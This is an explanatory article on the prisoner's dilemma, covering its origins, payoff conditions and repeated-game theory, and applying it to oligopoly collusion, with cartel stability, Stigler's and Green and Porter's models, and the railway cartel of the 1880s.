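# The prisoner's dilemma as a model of collusion, public goods and harm between neighbours, and its limits as an analogy

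## What is the prisoner's dilemma, and when does a situation count as one?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by making one choice, whatever the other does, but if both make it, they end up worse off than if both had made the opposite choice. In game theory, a field of mathematics, a "game" is any situation in which one person's result depends partly on what others choose, so the players may be firms, villagers or governments. Economists, lawyers and philosophers use the prisoner's dilemma to describe price-fixing, the funding of roads and defence, and quarrels over polluted water. In ordinary speech, people use the name much more loosely than the definition allows, for almost any case where two parties would gain by cooperating but find it hard.

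The story comes from Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician who gave a guest lecture at Stanford in May 1950 and wrote a one-page handout for it. Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García (2014), in *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?*, reproduce his wording. The police hold two men separately on a joint charge. If one confesses and the other does not, the confessor receives a reward of one unit and the other man pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one. If neither confesses, both go clear. Here are the four outcomes, with the first man's payoff written first:

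| | Second man stays silent | Second man confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First man stays silent** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **First man confesses** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the first man's partner stays silent, the first man gets +1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. If his partner confesses, he loses 1 by confessing and 2 by staying silent. Confessing leaves him one unit better off either way, so he doesn't need to guess what his partner will do. A move that is better for a player than any other, whatever the other players do, is called a dominant strategy. The second man is in the same position, so both confess, and each pays a fine that neither would have paid if both had stayed silent.

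### Origins

The game is slightly older than the story about the prisoners. Early in 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, which researched military strategy, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. They wanted to know whether people would settle on what game theorists now call a Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player gains by changing only their own move. In this game that means both players defect, but the colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, often cooperated. According to Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, Flood's 1952 report on the session was apparently the first published description of the game, and the two players in it had unequal payoffs.

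Tucker wanted to explain the same game to psychologists, and his handout called it only "a two-person dilemma". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credited him with the familiar name for years, but now records that it first appeared in print in 1957, in Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions*. Luce and Raiffa also changed the story. Their prisoners face years in jail, but the district attorney can convict them only on a petty charge unless one of them talks. Rasmusen (2000), in *Chapter Introductions for "Readings in Games and Information"*, asks whether the dilemma was discovered by the two men who devised the payoffs or the one who devised the story, but does not answer. Whether a real situation is a prisoner's dilemma depends only on the payoffs.

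### The payoff conditions

Game theorists call the two moves "cooperate" and "defect". Staying silent is cooperating and confessing is defecting, which can sound odd, since a man who confesses is being helpful to the police. The labels describe only what the players do to each other; the prosecutor and the public have no row or column in the table. The payoffs have names too. T, the temptation, goes to a lone defector. Each of two cooperators receives R, the reward, and each of two defectors receives P, the punishment. A lone cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. In Tucker's version T = 1, R = 0, P = −1 and S = −2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

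T > R > P > S.

T > R means that a player does better by defecting when the other cooperates, and P > S means that the same is true when the other defects, so defection is the dominant strategy. R > P means that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Without this last condition, both would still defect, but they would have no reason to regret it.

If the players meet only once, only the order of the payoffs matters, so Luce and Raiffa could replace fines with prison terms and keep the same game. The two players do not need identical payoffs. A large firm and a small one can be in the dilemma together if each ranks its own four outcomes in this order, and nobody has to compare their gains.

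The payoffs must reflect everything the players care about, which need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people pursuing any goals at all can frustrate one another's goals in this way. Two charities could therefore face the dilemma. But suppose that each of Tucker's prisoners would feel enough guilt about betraying a silent partner to outweigh the reward. T would then be lower than R, and the men would be in a different game with the same fines. An observer who sees only the fines can't tell which game it is.

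Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, because in every other outcome at least one prisoner would gain by switching to a confession. Yet both prisoners would do better if both stayed silent. Economists call one outcome Pareto-better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, so mutual silence is Pareto-better than mutual defection. It is not Pareto-better than a lone confession, because the prisoner who confessed alone would lose his reward. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that has a Pareto-better alternative, and it is the outcome two rational players reach.

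### Defection as the dominant move and as the only equilibrium

Tucker's prisoners choose at the same time and have two moves each. With more moves, or with moves in sequence, a game can still leave both players worse off than if they had cooperated, even when one of them has no dominant strategy. The philosopher David Hume described such a case two centuries before RAND. Two neighbours have corn that ripens a day apart, and each would profit from the other's help. The farmer who must choose first has no dominant strategy, because his best move depends on what he expects his neighbour to do. If she will help only if he does, helping gets him R and refusing gets him P. If she will refuse either way, helping gets him S and refusing still gets him P. Once he has helped her, she does better by staying at home (T > R), so he expects no return and stays at home too. In Hume's words, "both of us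 lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Hume's case an "equilibrium" prisoner's dilemma and Tucker's a "dominance" one. Tucker's prisoner can work out his best move from his own payoffs alone, so he would confess even if he thought his partner was a fool. Hume's farmer also needs a view about how his neighbour reasons, and a modest doubt about this can make it sensible for him to help. Firms are often in the farmer's position, because they can choose among many prices and quantities and seldom have one that is best whatever a rival does.

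### Two games that resemble it

Reversing the inequality T > R turns the prisoner's dilemma into a different game, the stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose the stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3 and a failed stag hunt is worth 0. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, because a hunter who is sure of his partner has no reason to go after a hare. Hunting hares separately is also an equilibrium. Doubt about the partner keeps the hunters from the stag. If the partner has a 50% chance of turning up, hunting the stag is worth 2 on average, less than the 3 from a hare.

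Reversing P > S gives the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves, which counts as cooperating, loses face. Each driver wants to go straight if the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash.

| Game | Payoff order | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection | Equilibria, if nobody randomises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
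| Stag hunt | R above T and P, and both of these above S | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Defect | Cooperate | One defects and the other cooperates |

People often confuse the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt, but the remedies differ. A credible assurance that the partner will cooperate solves the stag hunt but not the prisoner's dilemma, because a prisoner who knows that his partner will keep quiet still gains by confessing. Some theorists, including Ken Binmore and Robert Sugden, object to using the prisoner's dilemma as a model of how cooperation arises. They argue that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a true prisoner's dilemma, so there is no problem to solve. This seems right for a single meeting, but most of the interesting cases involve people who meet again.

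### Repetition

Suppose the same two players meet round after round, each sees what the other did, and neither knows which round will be the last. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth now, taking into account the chance that there is a next round. Suppose also that each player follows a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. A player facing grim trigger can keep cooperating or defect now, but after defecting can get at most P in each later round.

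- Keep cooperating: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)
- Defect now: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)
- Cooperating pays at least as well if R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, that is, if **δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

With Tucker's payoffs the threshold is 1/2, but other payoffs can move it considerably. In their laboratory experiment, Friedman and Oprea fixed R at 10 and S at 0. In the "Easy" version, T was 14 and P was 4, which would put the threshold at 0.4. In "Hard", T was 18 and P was 8, which would put it at 0.8. Players need more patience when the temptation is bigger or the punishment is milder. Theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that the players can't do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns defecting.

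When the game is repeated, mutual defection remains an equilibrium no matter how patient the players are. Against someone who always defects, a player who cooperates gets S instead of the higher payoff P in that round and gains nothing in later rounds. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it.

The repeated game looks a lot like a stag hunt. Suppose the players have Tucker's payoffs with δ = 3/4, and each chooses once and for all between grim trigger and permanent defection. Two grim-trigger players get a total of 0 each. A permanent defector gets −2 against grim trigger and −4 against another defector, while a grim-trigger player gets −5 against a defector. These payoffs are in the same order as in a stag hunt, so doubt about the other player matters again.

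The formula leaves this doubt out. S does not appear in it because neither player is ever the lone cooperator when both follow grim trigger. Real players still seem to worry about S. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 experimental papers with 2,415 subjects and found less cooperation where the lone cooperator stood to lose more. They also estimated how often experienced players would cooperate in the opening round for one set of payoffs, whose threshold is one third. In their fifteenth repeated game, about 20 percent would cooperate if the chance of a further round was roughly 0.1, and 81 percent if it was roughly 0.9. At 0.5, which is well above the threshold, only 50 percent would. Among players new to the game, the estimates varied much less, from 49 to 62 percent.

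If players know which round is the last, theory predicts that they will never cooperate. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't earn any later cooperation, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, made this point in comments on Flood's draft, but added that one could hardly expect people to reason backwards through a hundred moves. He was right that people don't play this way. In ten-round games, as Friedman and Oprea recount, most experienced subjects cooperate early on, begin to stop around the fifth round and rarely cooperate after the eighth. In their own experiment, pairs of students met for sixty seconds at a time. Once the students had some practice, the rate of mutual cooperation was zero when the minute contained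 a single choice and about 30 percent when it contained eight, though the theory predicts none in either case.

### More than two players

A many-player prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting, however many of the others cooperate, but everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. The theorist Per Molander uses a stricter definition, which also requires each additional cooperator to raise the group's total payoff. Some well-known examples don't meet this requirement. When herders share a pasture and "cooperating" means keeping one's cow at home, they all prefer an empty pasture to a ruined one, but they would do better still with a few cows grazing. Under the first definition, therefore, universal cooperation need not be the best outcome.

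### Externalities and public goods

Situations that involve externalities or public goods might have this structure. An externality is a cost or benefit to someone other than the person who acts, for which nobody pays. Defection in the two-player table always imposes one, since it lowers the other player's payoff whichever move that player makes. A public good, such as clean air or national defence, is one that people can enjoy without paying for it and that one person's use does not diminish.

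Rival firms fit the table when each would earn more by expanding its sales while the others hold back, though all earn more if all hold back than if all expand. Members of a community fit it when each would rather let others pay for a public good, though all would rather pay for it together than go without. Neighbours fit it when each saves money or trouble by ignoring the harm they cause the other, though both would be better off if both took care.

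## Why does restricting output put rival firms in a prisoner's dilemma?

Firms that sell the same product to the same customers get a higher price when they sell less in total. Any one firm can raise the price by selling less, but it alone loses sales, while its rivals also get the higher price. Gregory Mankiw's textbook chapter *Oligopoly* (a market with only a few sellers) gives a simple example. Two firms own the only wells in a town, pumping costs them nothing, and each firm decides every week how many gallons to bring to market. If they bring Q gallons in total, the price per gallon is 120 − Q dollars.

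A single owner of both wells would sell 60 gallons at $60 and earn $3,600, the most that anyone can get out of this market. The two firms can earn the same total by selling 30 gallons each, which gives them $1,800 apiece. Economists call it collusion when rival firms restrict output or raise prices together, by agreement or by tacit understanding, and they call the group a cartel. But each firm could also bring 40 gallons. Here are the weekly profits in dollars, with the first firm's profit written first:

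| | Second firm makes 30 | Second firm makes 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm makes 30** | 1,800, 1,800 | 1,500, 2,000 |
| **First firm makes 40** | 2,000, 1,500 | 1,600, 1,600 |

T is $2,000, R is $1,800, P is $1,600 and S is $1,500, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Making 40 gallons instead of 30 earns a firm $200 more if its rival makes 30, and $100 more if its rival makes 40. Both firms therefore make 40, and each earns $200 less than if both had made 30. "Cooperating" here means keeping the price at $60 instead of $40, at the customers' expense.

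When both firms make 30 gallons, each is tempted to make more. A 31st gallon sells for $59 but lowers the price of the firm's other 30 gallons by a dollar each, so the firm gains $29. Its rival's 30 gallons also sell for a dollar less, so the rival loses $30. Together the firms are a dollar worse off, but the firm that made the extra gallon counts only its own $29 gain. If it raises its output to 40, it gains $200 and its rival loses $300. Either firm's extra output imposes this externality on the other.

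The French mathematician Augustin Cournot described the same problem in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), more than a century before Tucker's handout. He imagined two owners of identical springs and argued that they don't stop at the output that would give both of them the greatest income because, if one did, the other could gain for a while by choosing a different output.

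### When the firms can choose any output

A real firm can choose outputs other than 30 or 40 gallons. If its rival makes q gallons, a firm that makes x gallons earns x(120 − q − x), which is largest when x = (120 − q)/2. The best reply is therefore 45 gallons if the rival makes 30, which earns $2,025, 40 if the rival makes 40, and 30 if the rival makes 60. Since the best output depends on what the rival does, no output is dominant. Even between the original two choices, 40 gallons isn't always better than 30, because a firm whose rival makes 60 earns $900 with 30 gallons and only $800 with 40.

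When the firms are free to choose their outputs, 40 gallons each is still an equilibrium. It is the only pair of outputs at which each firm is making its best reply to the other, and both firms earn less there than at 30 each. So the open game is a prisoner's dilemma in the weaker sense that also covers Hume's farmers. Mankiw calls the 40–40 outcome a Nash equilibrium in the open game, and calls 40 a dominant strategy once he has put the choice into a table with two outputs.

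The familiar two-by-two table comes from allowing just two outputs, and the result depends on which two:

| Outputs available | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or 40 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,500 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 or 45 | 2,025 | 1,800 | 1,350 | 1,350 | Borderline, since P = S |
| 30 or 50 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | Chicken |

If the firms choose between making 30 and 50, the market, costs and cartel are the same as before, but a firm that expects its rival to make 50 now does better by making 30. Readers can't see this in many textbooks, which give the four profits without a demand curve. In the University of Hawaii's *Oligopoly*, for example, two firms earn $1,000 each if both hold output down and $400 each if both increase it. If only one increases output, it earns $1,500 and the other earns $200. Increasing output is the dominant strategy in that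 table, but a reader can't work out what a third output would earn.

Two rational firms can still reason their way to 40. Neither ever gains by making more than 60 gallons, the amount it would make as a monopolist. If both know this, neither should make less than 30, the best reply to 60. Then neither should make more than 45, then neither less than 37.5, and so on towards 40. Only the fourth step rules out the cartel output of 30. Lecture slides from the University of Warwick use the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate dominant strategies and the output game to illustrate this kind of elimination. Like Hume's farmer, a firm needs a view of how its rival thinks, which here includes what the rival thinks about the firm's own reasoning, and so on for several layers.

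Because neither firm has a dominant output, a firm that commits itself to a large output can force its rival to produce less, as Athens University of Economics and Business' *Industrial Economics TA Session 2* (2026) points out. If one well owner could commit to 60 gallons, the other's best reply would be 30. The first would earn $1,800, as much as in the cartel, and the second only $900. In Tucker's game, by contrast, a prisoner gains nothing by confessing first and letting his partner know, because his partner was going to confess anyway.

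### Meeting every week

Cournot thought that an owner who raised output above the cartel level would "soon be punished for his mistake". Suppose one firm moves from 30 gallons to 45 and earns $2,025. Its rival's best reply is to produce 37.5 gallons, which cuts the first firm's profit to about $1,688, less than it earned in the cartel. Further replies bring both firms' output closer to 40 gallons. Cournot concluded that the most profitable arrangement "can only be maintained by means of a formal engagement", because people make errors and lack foresight.

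In modern theory, the threat of punishment can hold the arrangement together without a formal agreement. James Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) showed this for games that go on indefinitely, known as supergames. The firms play grim trigger, with the one-round equilibrium of 40 gallons each as the punishment. The threat is credible because, once both firms are making 40, neither can gain by making anything else. According to Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), most research on such games had assumed that players do not discount the future, and Friedman was an early exception. Discounting matters because without it a single week's gain would count for nothing against an endless future, and no cartel member would be tempted to cheat.

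The condition for cooperation is the one for grim trigger, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). If a cheating firm could only make 40 gallons, the threshold would be 200/400, or 1/2. But the best deviation is 45 gallons, so T is 2,025:

δ ≥ (2,025 − 1,800)/(2,025 − 1,600) = 225/425 = **9/17**, or about 0.53.

A firm that cheats gains $225 once and then loses $200 every week afterwards. If the firms are sure to meet again, cheating is profitable only when the interest rate is above about 89 percent a week. If they don't care about interest, a 53 percent chance of another week is enough to deter cheating. These conditions are not demanding, at least when a rival can see the extra output and respond within a week. A "round" in the formula is the time a rival takes to notice and respond, so if the delay is long enough, even patient firms may find cheating profitable.

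Firms below the threshold can still collude by restricting output less, because a smaller restriction is less tempting to break. If they aim for 36 gallons each, the price is $48 and each earns $1,728. A firm that deviates does best by producing 42 gallons, which earns it $1,764, and the threshold falls to 0.22.

Farrell, in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects*, objects that the standard theory is about whether firms will stick to a common understanding and assumes that they already have one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two well owners could sustain 30 gallons each, but also 28 and 32, 36 each, or 40 each. The condition doesn't determine which of these they will choose. Choosing one is a coordination problem, as in the stag hunt, and talking can help the firms solve it even if no court will enforce what they say.

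### More firms

With n identical firms, each makes 60/n gallons in the cartel and earns 3,600/n. A cheat's best output is 30(n + 1)/n, which earns 900(n + 1)²/n². After the collapse each firm makes 120/(n + 1) and earns 14,400/(n + 1)². Putting these profits into the condition gives

δ ≥ **(n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n)**.

The threshold is the same for any straight-line demand curve and any constant cost per unit, because these change only the scale of the profits.

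| Firms | Cartel output of each | Cartel profit (R) | Best profit from cheating (T) | Profit after collapse (P) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 1,800 | 2,025 | 1,600 | 9/17, about 0.53 |
| 3 | 20 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 900 | 4/7, about 0.57 |
| 10 | 6 | 360 | 1,089 | 119 | 121/161, about 0.75 |

The threshold rises because each member of a large cartel makes only a small part of the total output, so when it cheats, the fall in price hurts mainly the others. A firm in a cartel of two raises its profit by an eighth when it cheats, but a firm in a cartel of ten can go from 6 gallons to 33 and triple its profit. The collapse of the cartel also costs a firm more in the larger cartel, two thirds of its profit instead of a ninth. But a firm can't lose more than its whole cartel profit, while the profit from cheating, as a multiple of the cartel profit, grows without limit as n rises.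 The threshold therefore approaches 1, and for any given degree of patience, the full cartel fails once there are enough firms. That may take many firms, since ten that are sure to meet again could still collude at an interest rate of 33 percent a round.

These figures assume that the firms punish a cheat by going back to the ordinary equilibrium. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a lecture chapter on implicit cartels, also works out a "carrot and stick" strategy. After any deviation, both well owners would bring 120 gallons for one week, which drives the price to zero, and then return to 30. If either refuses to take part, the price war starts again the next week. A cheat now gains $225 and loses the whole $1,800 a week later, so the threshold for two firms falls from 9/17 to 1/8. Among ten firms, the war would have to last at least three weeks, because a cheat gains $729 and loses only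 $360 for each week of war.

### Competing on price

The well owners choose quantities and let the market set the price. Many firms instead set a price and sell as much as customers want at that price. If their goods are identical, customers all go to the cheapest seller, so a firm that undercuts its rivals even slightly takes the whole market. In the same town, two firms that both charge $60 earn $1,800 each. If one charges $59, it sells all 61 gallons that customers want at that price and earns $3,599, while its rival earns nothing. If both charge $59, each earns $1,799.50. With only these two prices available, the firms are in a strict prisoner's dilemma. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2011), in *Oligopoly as a Socially Embedded Dilemma*, describe competition in these terms, with the monopoly price as cooperation and undercutting as defection.

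But the firms have no reason to stop at $59, since each would gain by charging $58. The same is true at every price above cost, so in a single meeting the price falls to cost, which is zero here. Again no price is dominant, because the best price is always just below the rival's. The firms earn nothing, compared with $1,600 each when they choose quantities. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, though. A firm gains less from undercutting if it can't pump enough to supply the whole town, or if some customers prefer its rival's product.

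Repetition can sustain this cartel too. A cheat takes nearly the whole monopoly profit once and earns nothing afterwards, so with n firms the threshold is 1 − 1/n. For two firms it is 1/2, slightly below the 9/17 for firms that choose quantities. Athens University of Economics and Business explains that the temptation to cheat is greater in price competition, but the much harsher punishment more than offsets it. This holds only for two firms. With three, the threshold is higher for firms that choose prices, at 2/3 against 4/7, and with ten it is 0.9 against 0.75.

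Cartels are harder to sustain when firms' costs differ. In one of the Athens exercises, demand is 20 minus the price, and four firms share the market equally at a price of 12. One firm has a unit cost of 4 and the others have a unit cost of 5. The low-cost firm earns 16 a round in the cartel and 64 in the round when it undercuts. After the cartel collapses, it still earns 15 a round, because it can price just below its rivals' cost and take every customer. It will therefore cooperate only if its discount factor is at least 48/49, while the others need only 3/4.

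In a second exercise, two of three firms merge and their cost falls from 6 to zero, while the remaining firm's cost stays at 6. The merged firm earns 45.5 a round if it splits the market equally with its rival at a price of 13, and 84 if they compete. R is now lower than P for the merged firm, so it isn't in a prisoner's dilemma and wouldn't accept an equal split however patient it was.

### The high price as a collective good

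Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, connected the cartel's problem with that of paying for defence or policing. He defined a collective good as one that cannot feasibly be withheld from the others in a group if anyone in the group consumes it. A high price is a collective good for the firms in an industry, since even firms that did nothing to raise it can sell at it. Each firm contributes by producing less, but in Olson's words it is in each firm's interest "that the other firms pay the cost".

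Suppose both well owners are producing 40 gallons and one cuts back to 30, which raises the price from $40 to $50. That firm loses $100 and its rival gains $400. The rival is a free rider, someone who enjoys a shared good without contributing to it. If the rival then cuts back too, it loses $200 and the first firm gains $300. Each cut costs the firm that makes it, yet after both cuts each firm is $200 better off. For the firms, this is the same problem villagers face when each would rather let the others pay for a road. *Competition as a socially desirable dilemma* models an oligopoly literally as a public good to which firms contribute.

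A high price is only partly a public good. One villager's use of a road takes little away from the others, but only 60 gallons can be sold at $60, so each gallon one firm sells at that price is one the other cannot sell. Olson conceded in a footnote that his use of the idea was "over-broad". He called the high price an "exclusive" collective good, because the firms that enjoy it want as few others as possible to share it. A third well would cut each cartel member's profit from $1,800 to $1,200. When the same firms lobby for a tariff, however, they welcome anyone who will help.

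Olson also argued that a cartel usually needs every firm in the industry to take part, unless the outsiders' costs rise steeply as they expand. If one well owner held the price at $60 while the other expanded, it would sell nothing and the other would earn the whole $3,600. A cartel that adjusts its output sensibly does only slightly better. Suppose that nine firms out of ten act as a single seller and the tenth stays out. Each of the nine earns about $178, more than the $119 it would earn without a cartel, but the outsider earns $1,600. If two firms stay out, each of the remaining eight earns $112.50, less than it would earn without a cartel.

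## What holds real cartels together, and what breaks them?

Real rivals often can't see each other's output every week, as the two well owners could. A firm can keep its list price at the agreed level and quietly offer a large customer a discount, and the rival that loses this customer may not know why. Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that detecting secret price cuts is the main problem a cartel has to solve. Any member that can secretly break the agreement gains by doing so, and the others usually have only poor evidence of who is cutting prices.

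Suppose that rivals have a 1 percent chance of discovering each secret discount. If a firm gives the discount to n customers, the chance that rivals discover at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 percent for 100 customers and more than 99.99 percent for 1,000. A firm that wants to cheat should therefore offer discounts to a few large buyers and charge everyone else the cartel price. Stigler also predicted that collusion would work best against governments, because they open sealed bids in public and so reveal any price cut to every bidder. He expected it to work badly in construction, where buyers keep changing and a firm has no regular customers whose loss would suggest that a rival was cheating.

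If nobody tells a firm about a rival's discounts, it has to infer them from the customers it loses. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, since the chance of losing 20 or more is about one in twelve. A player who loses 400 rounds out of 1,000 at the same odds should suspect that the die is loaded.

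In Stigler's version, a firm suspects a rival of cheating if the firm loses unusually many customers and that rival gains an unusually large share of them. He calculated how much business a cheat could take without arousing suspicion. With 100 buyers, 95 percent of whom normally stay with their supplier, one of two sellers could gain about 3 percent in sales. One of ten sellers could take about 4 percent from each of its nine rivals, or 38 percent in all. So having more firms also makes collusion harder because cheating is easier to hide when many rivals each lose a little, an effect that the discount-factor threshold leaves out.

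### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984) showed in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* that price wars could help keep an agreement going, whereas Stigler saw them as its collapse. In their model, each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not what the others produce. Demand also varies at random, so a low price could result from either cheating or weak demand.

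The well owners can illustrate this. Suppose that each can make 30 or 45 gallons, and that they agree on a trigger price. If both make 30, weak demand alone pushes the price below the trigger in one week out of 40. If one makes 45, the price falls below it in one week out of five. Whenever it does, both owners make 40 gallons for the next ten weeks, as they would without a cartel, and then go back to 30. If they are patient enough that we can ignore discounting, the sums are as follows:

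- While nobody cheats, 40 weeks of collusion are followed on average by ten weeks of war. Each firm earns (40 × 1,800 + 10 × 1,600)/50 = $1,760 a week on average.
- In a war, each firm earns $160 a week less than this average, so a war costs it $1,600.
- A firm that makes 45 gallons for one week gains $225. It also raises the chance of a war by 17.5 percentage points, which costs it 0.175 × 1,600 = **$280**.

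Cheating doesn't pay, so neither firm cheats, but a price war still breaks out about once a year. If the wars lasted only five weeks, the added risk of a war would cost a cheating firm $156, and cheating would pay.

In this equilibrium, both owners know that neither has cheated, because each can work out that the other had no reason to. When the price drops, they can be sure that demand was weak, but they still have to fight. If they forgave low prices whenever they were sure neither had cheated, a low price would never lead to a war, and each would then gain by making 45 gallons. As with grim trigger, neither can do better by leaving the war early.

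A firm that could choose any output would be tempted to make one more gallon, which earns it $29 and barely changes the chance of a price war. Green and Porter's condition is that the gain from a small increase in output must exactly equal the expected loss from the added risk of war. To meet this condition, the firms may have to restrict output less than a monopolist would. They give up some profit in normal weeks but have fewer or shorter wars.

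The one-shot prisoner's dilemma predicts that firms will always compete. Grim trigger with perfect information predicts that patient firms will always collude and never carry out the punishment. Neither predicts a market that alternates between competition and collusion. Before Green and Porter, economists often took repeated price wars as a sign that collusion kept failing, and some concluded that the authorities had no need to intervene. In Green and Porter's model, a cartel may have regular price wars even when it is working as well as it can.

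They said this applies only to stable industries where firms sell the same product, choose only how much to produce, and have imperfect information about their rivals. When a public body opens sealed bids and announces the winner, a firm can see at once that a rival has bid out of turn, so the firms have no need to fight after bad luck.

### The railway cartel of the 1880s

Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s met these conditions quite well. The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of railways that carried grain and other goods from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It set official rates and allotted each company a share of the traffic. It was legal because it predated the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against cartels, but the members had to police themselves.

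Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data on the railway cartel from 1880 to 1886. He tested whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain the movements in rates and tonnage, or whether the railways had also switched between colluding and competing. He rejected the explanation based on demand and costs alone.

*Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) describes the data and repeats Porter's estimates. The data cover 328 weeks, during which the cartel had between three and five railways. The official rate for grain averaged about 25 cents per hundred pounds and ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents. Porter had one record of whether members were keeping to the agreement, based on reports in the *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune*. He did not entirely trust it, so he also estimated the periods of collusion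 from the rates and tonnage. The press reports give 203 weeks of collusion, and the statistical method gives 246.

In Mariuzzo and Walsh's replication, the rate for a given tonnage was about 44 percent higher in weeks of collusion when those weeks were identified from press reports, and about 87 percent higher when they were estimated.

The railways apparently kept their rate below the monopoly level, as Green and Porter's model allows. When the rate rose by 1 percent, tonnage fell by an estimated 0.7 to 0.9 percent, roughly. A monopolist would therefore have raised the rate further, because it would have taken in more money and had less grain to carry.

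The cause of the price wars is harder to establish. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) compared Green and Porter's theory with one by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner. In their theory, firms know the state of demand, and collusion is hardest during a boom because a firm can gain more by cheating then, while its punishment comes later, when demand may be back to normal. The cartel therefore has to lower its price during booms to keep its members from cheating.

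Ellison found some support for Green and Porter. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, he found little evidence that an unusual market share for one railway had set off the price wars, and random changes in demand seemed to matter more. Mariuzzo and Walsh themselves point to unexpected changes in New York grain prices. One case they discuss is a sudden jump in the grain price, after which the railways would have wished they had shipped more. That is a kind of bad luck, but not the drop in demand in Green and Porter's model.

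The price wars also look like irregular events in a changing industry. According to press reports, the cartel colluded in all 52 weeks of 1880, 15 weeks of 1881, 48 of 1882, 47 of 1883, 22 of 1884 and 12 of 1885. A new railway, the Chicago and Atlantic, entered in mid-1883. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that dividing the traffic with a newcomer may have contributed to the later wars.

Another explanation is the discount factor. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) compares the railway cartel with the express companies' cartel of the same years. The railway cartel broke down often, while the express cartel never did. The railways had large debts and the express companies were creditors. A firm in debt may need cash now badly enough to give up larger profits later. Two cartels are a small sample, but the difference is in the direction the repeated dilemma predicts.

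### How long cartels last

Many cartels collapse quickly, but many others last for years despite the temptation to cheat. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews studies of cartels convicted by the authorities, legal international cartels, legal domestic cartels and export cartels. The average duration in these studies ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. In most of the samples, between an eighth and three eighths of the cartels lasted at least ten years.

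Cartel lifespans vary widely around the average. In a sample of 42 international cartels that American or European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, a large group lasted only a year and about twice as many lasted between four and six years. Producers of aluminium phosphide began fixing prices in January 1990 and had stopped by November because one of the main firms refused to cooperate. A cartel in sorbates, which are food preservatives, lasted from 1979 to 1997, and the De Beers diamond cartel went a hundred years before its first breakdown.

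These figures are hard to interpret. Many of the cases come from prosecutions, and nobody knows whether the cartels that were caught resemble those that escaped. A cartel can also exist on paper long after it has stopped affecting prices, and one that breaks down and re-forms could count as one long-lived cartel or two short-lived ones. In one sample of cartels from between the world wars, the 28 that ended before the Second World War lasted 3.7 years on average, but the average rises to 8.3 years if those that the war cut short are included.

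The simple dilemma only partly explains why cartels fail. In Paul Eckbo's study of 23 international cartels, ten ended because of internal conflict or defection, as did 59 percent of his second sample of 29. In Suslow's sample, about a quarter ended because of conflict or cheating. But "internal conflict" includes quarrels over how to divide the profits, which are different from secret cheating. Taking the case studies into account, Levenstein and Suslow conclude that cheating occasionally breaks up cartels, but that they more often fail because new firms enter the market or members can't agree on new terms when conditions change.

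A two-firm table cannot represent either problem. Entry requires a third firm, attracted by the high price. American salt producers tried many legal and illegal ways of fixing prices in the nineteenth century, but each arrangement collapsed within a year or two because newcomers could start producing salt too easily. Shipping cartels had more success at keeping others out. When a small firm began serving their ports, they sometimes cut prices there by half for about three months. They fought these price wars against outsiders, not to punish members for defecting.

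The payoff table leaves out bargaining because it fixes each firm's payoff from cooperating. Real firms have to agree on what cooperation means, and may have to renegotiate when costs or demand change. A firm that has built a new plant, for example, may want a bigger quota and start a price war to show that it could do well without the cartel. To outsiders, the price war looks much like punishment for cheating, but the firm wants to stay in the cartel with a larger share of the profits.

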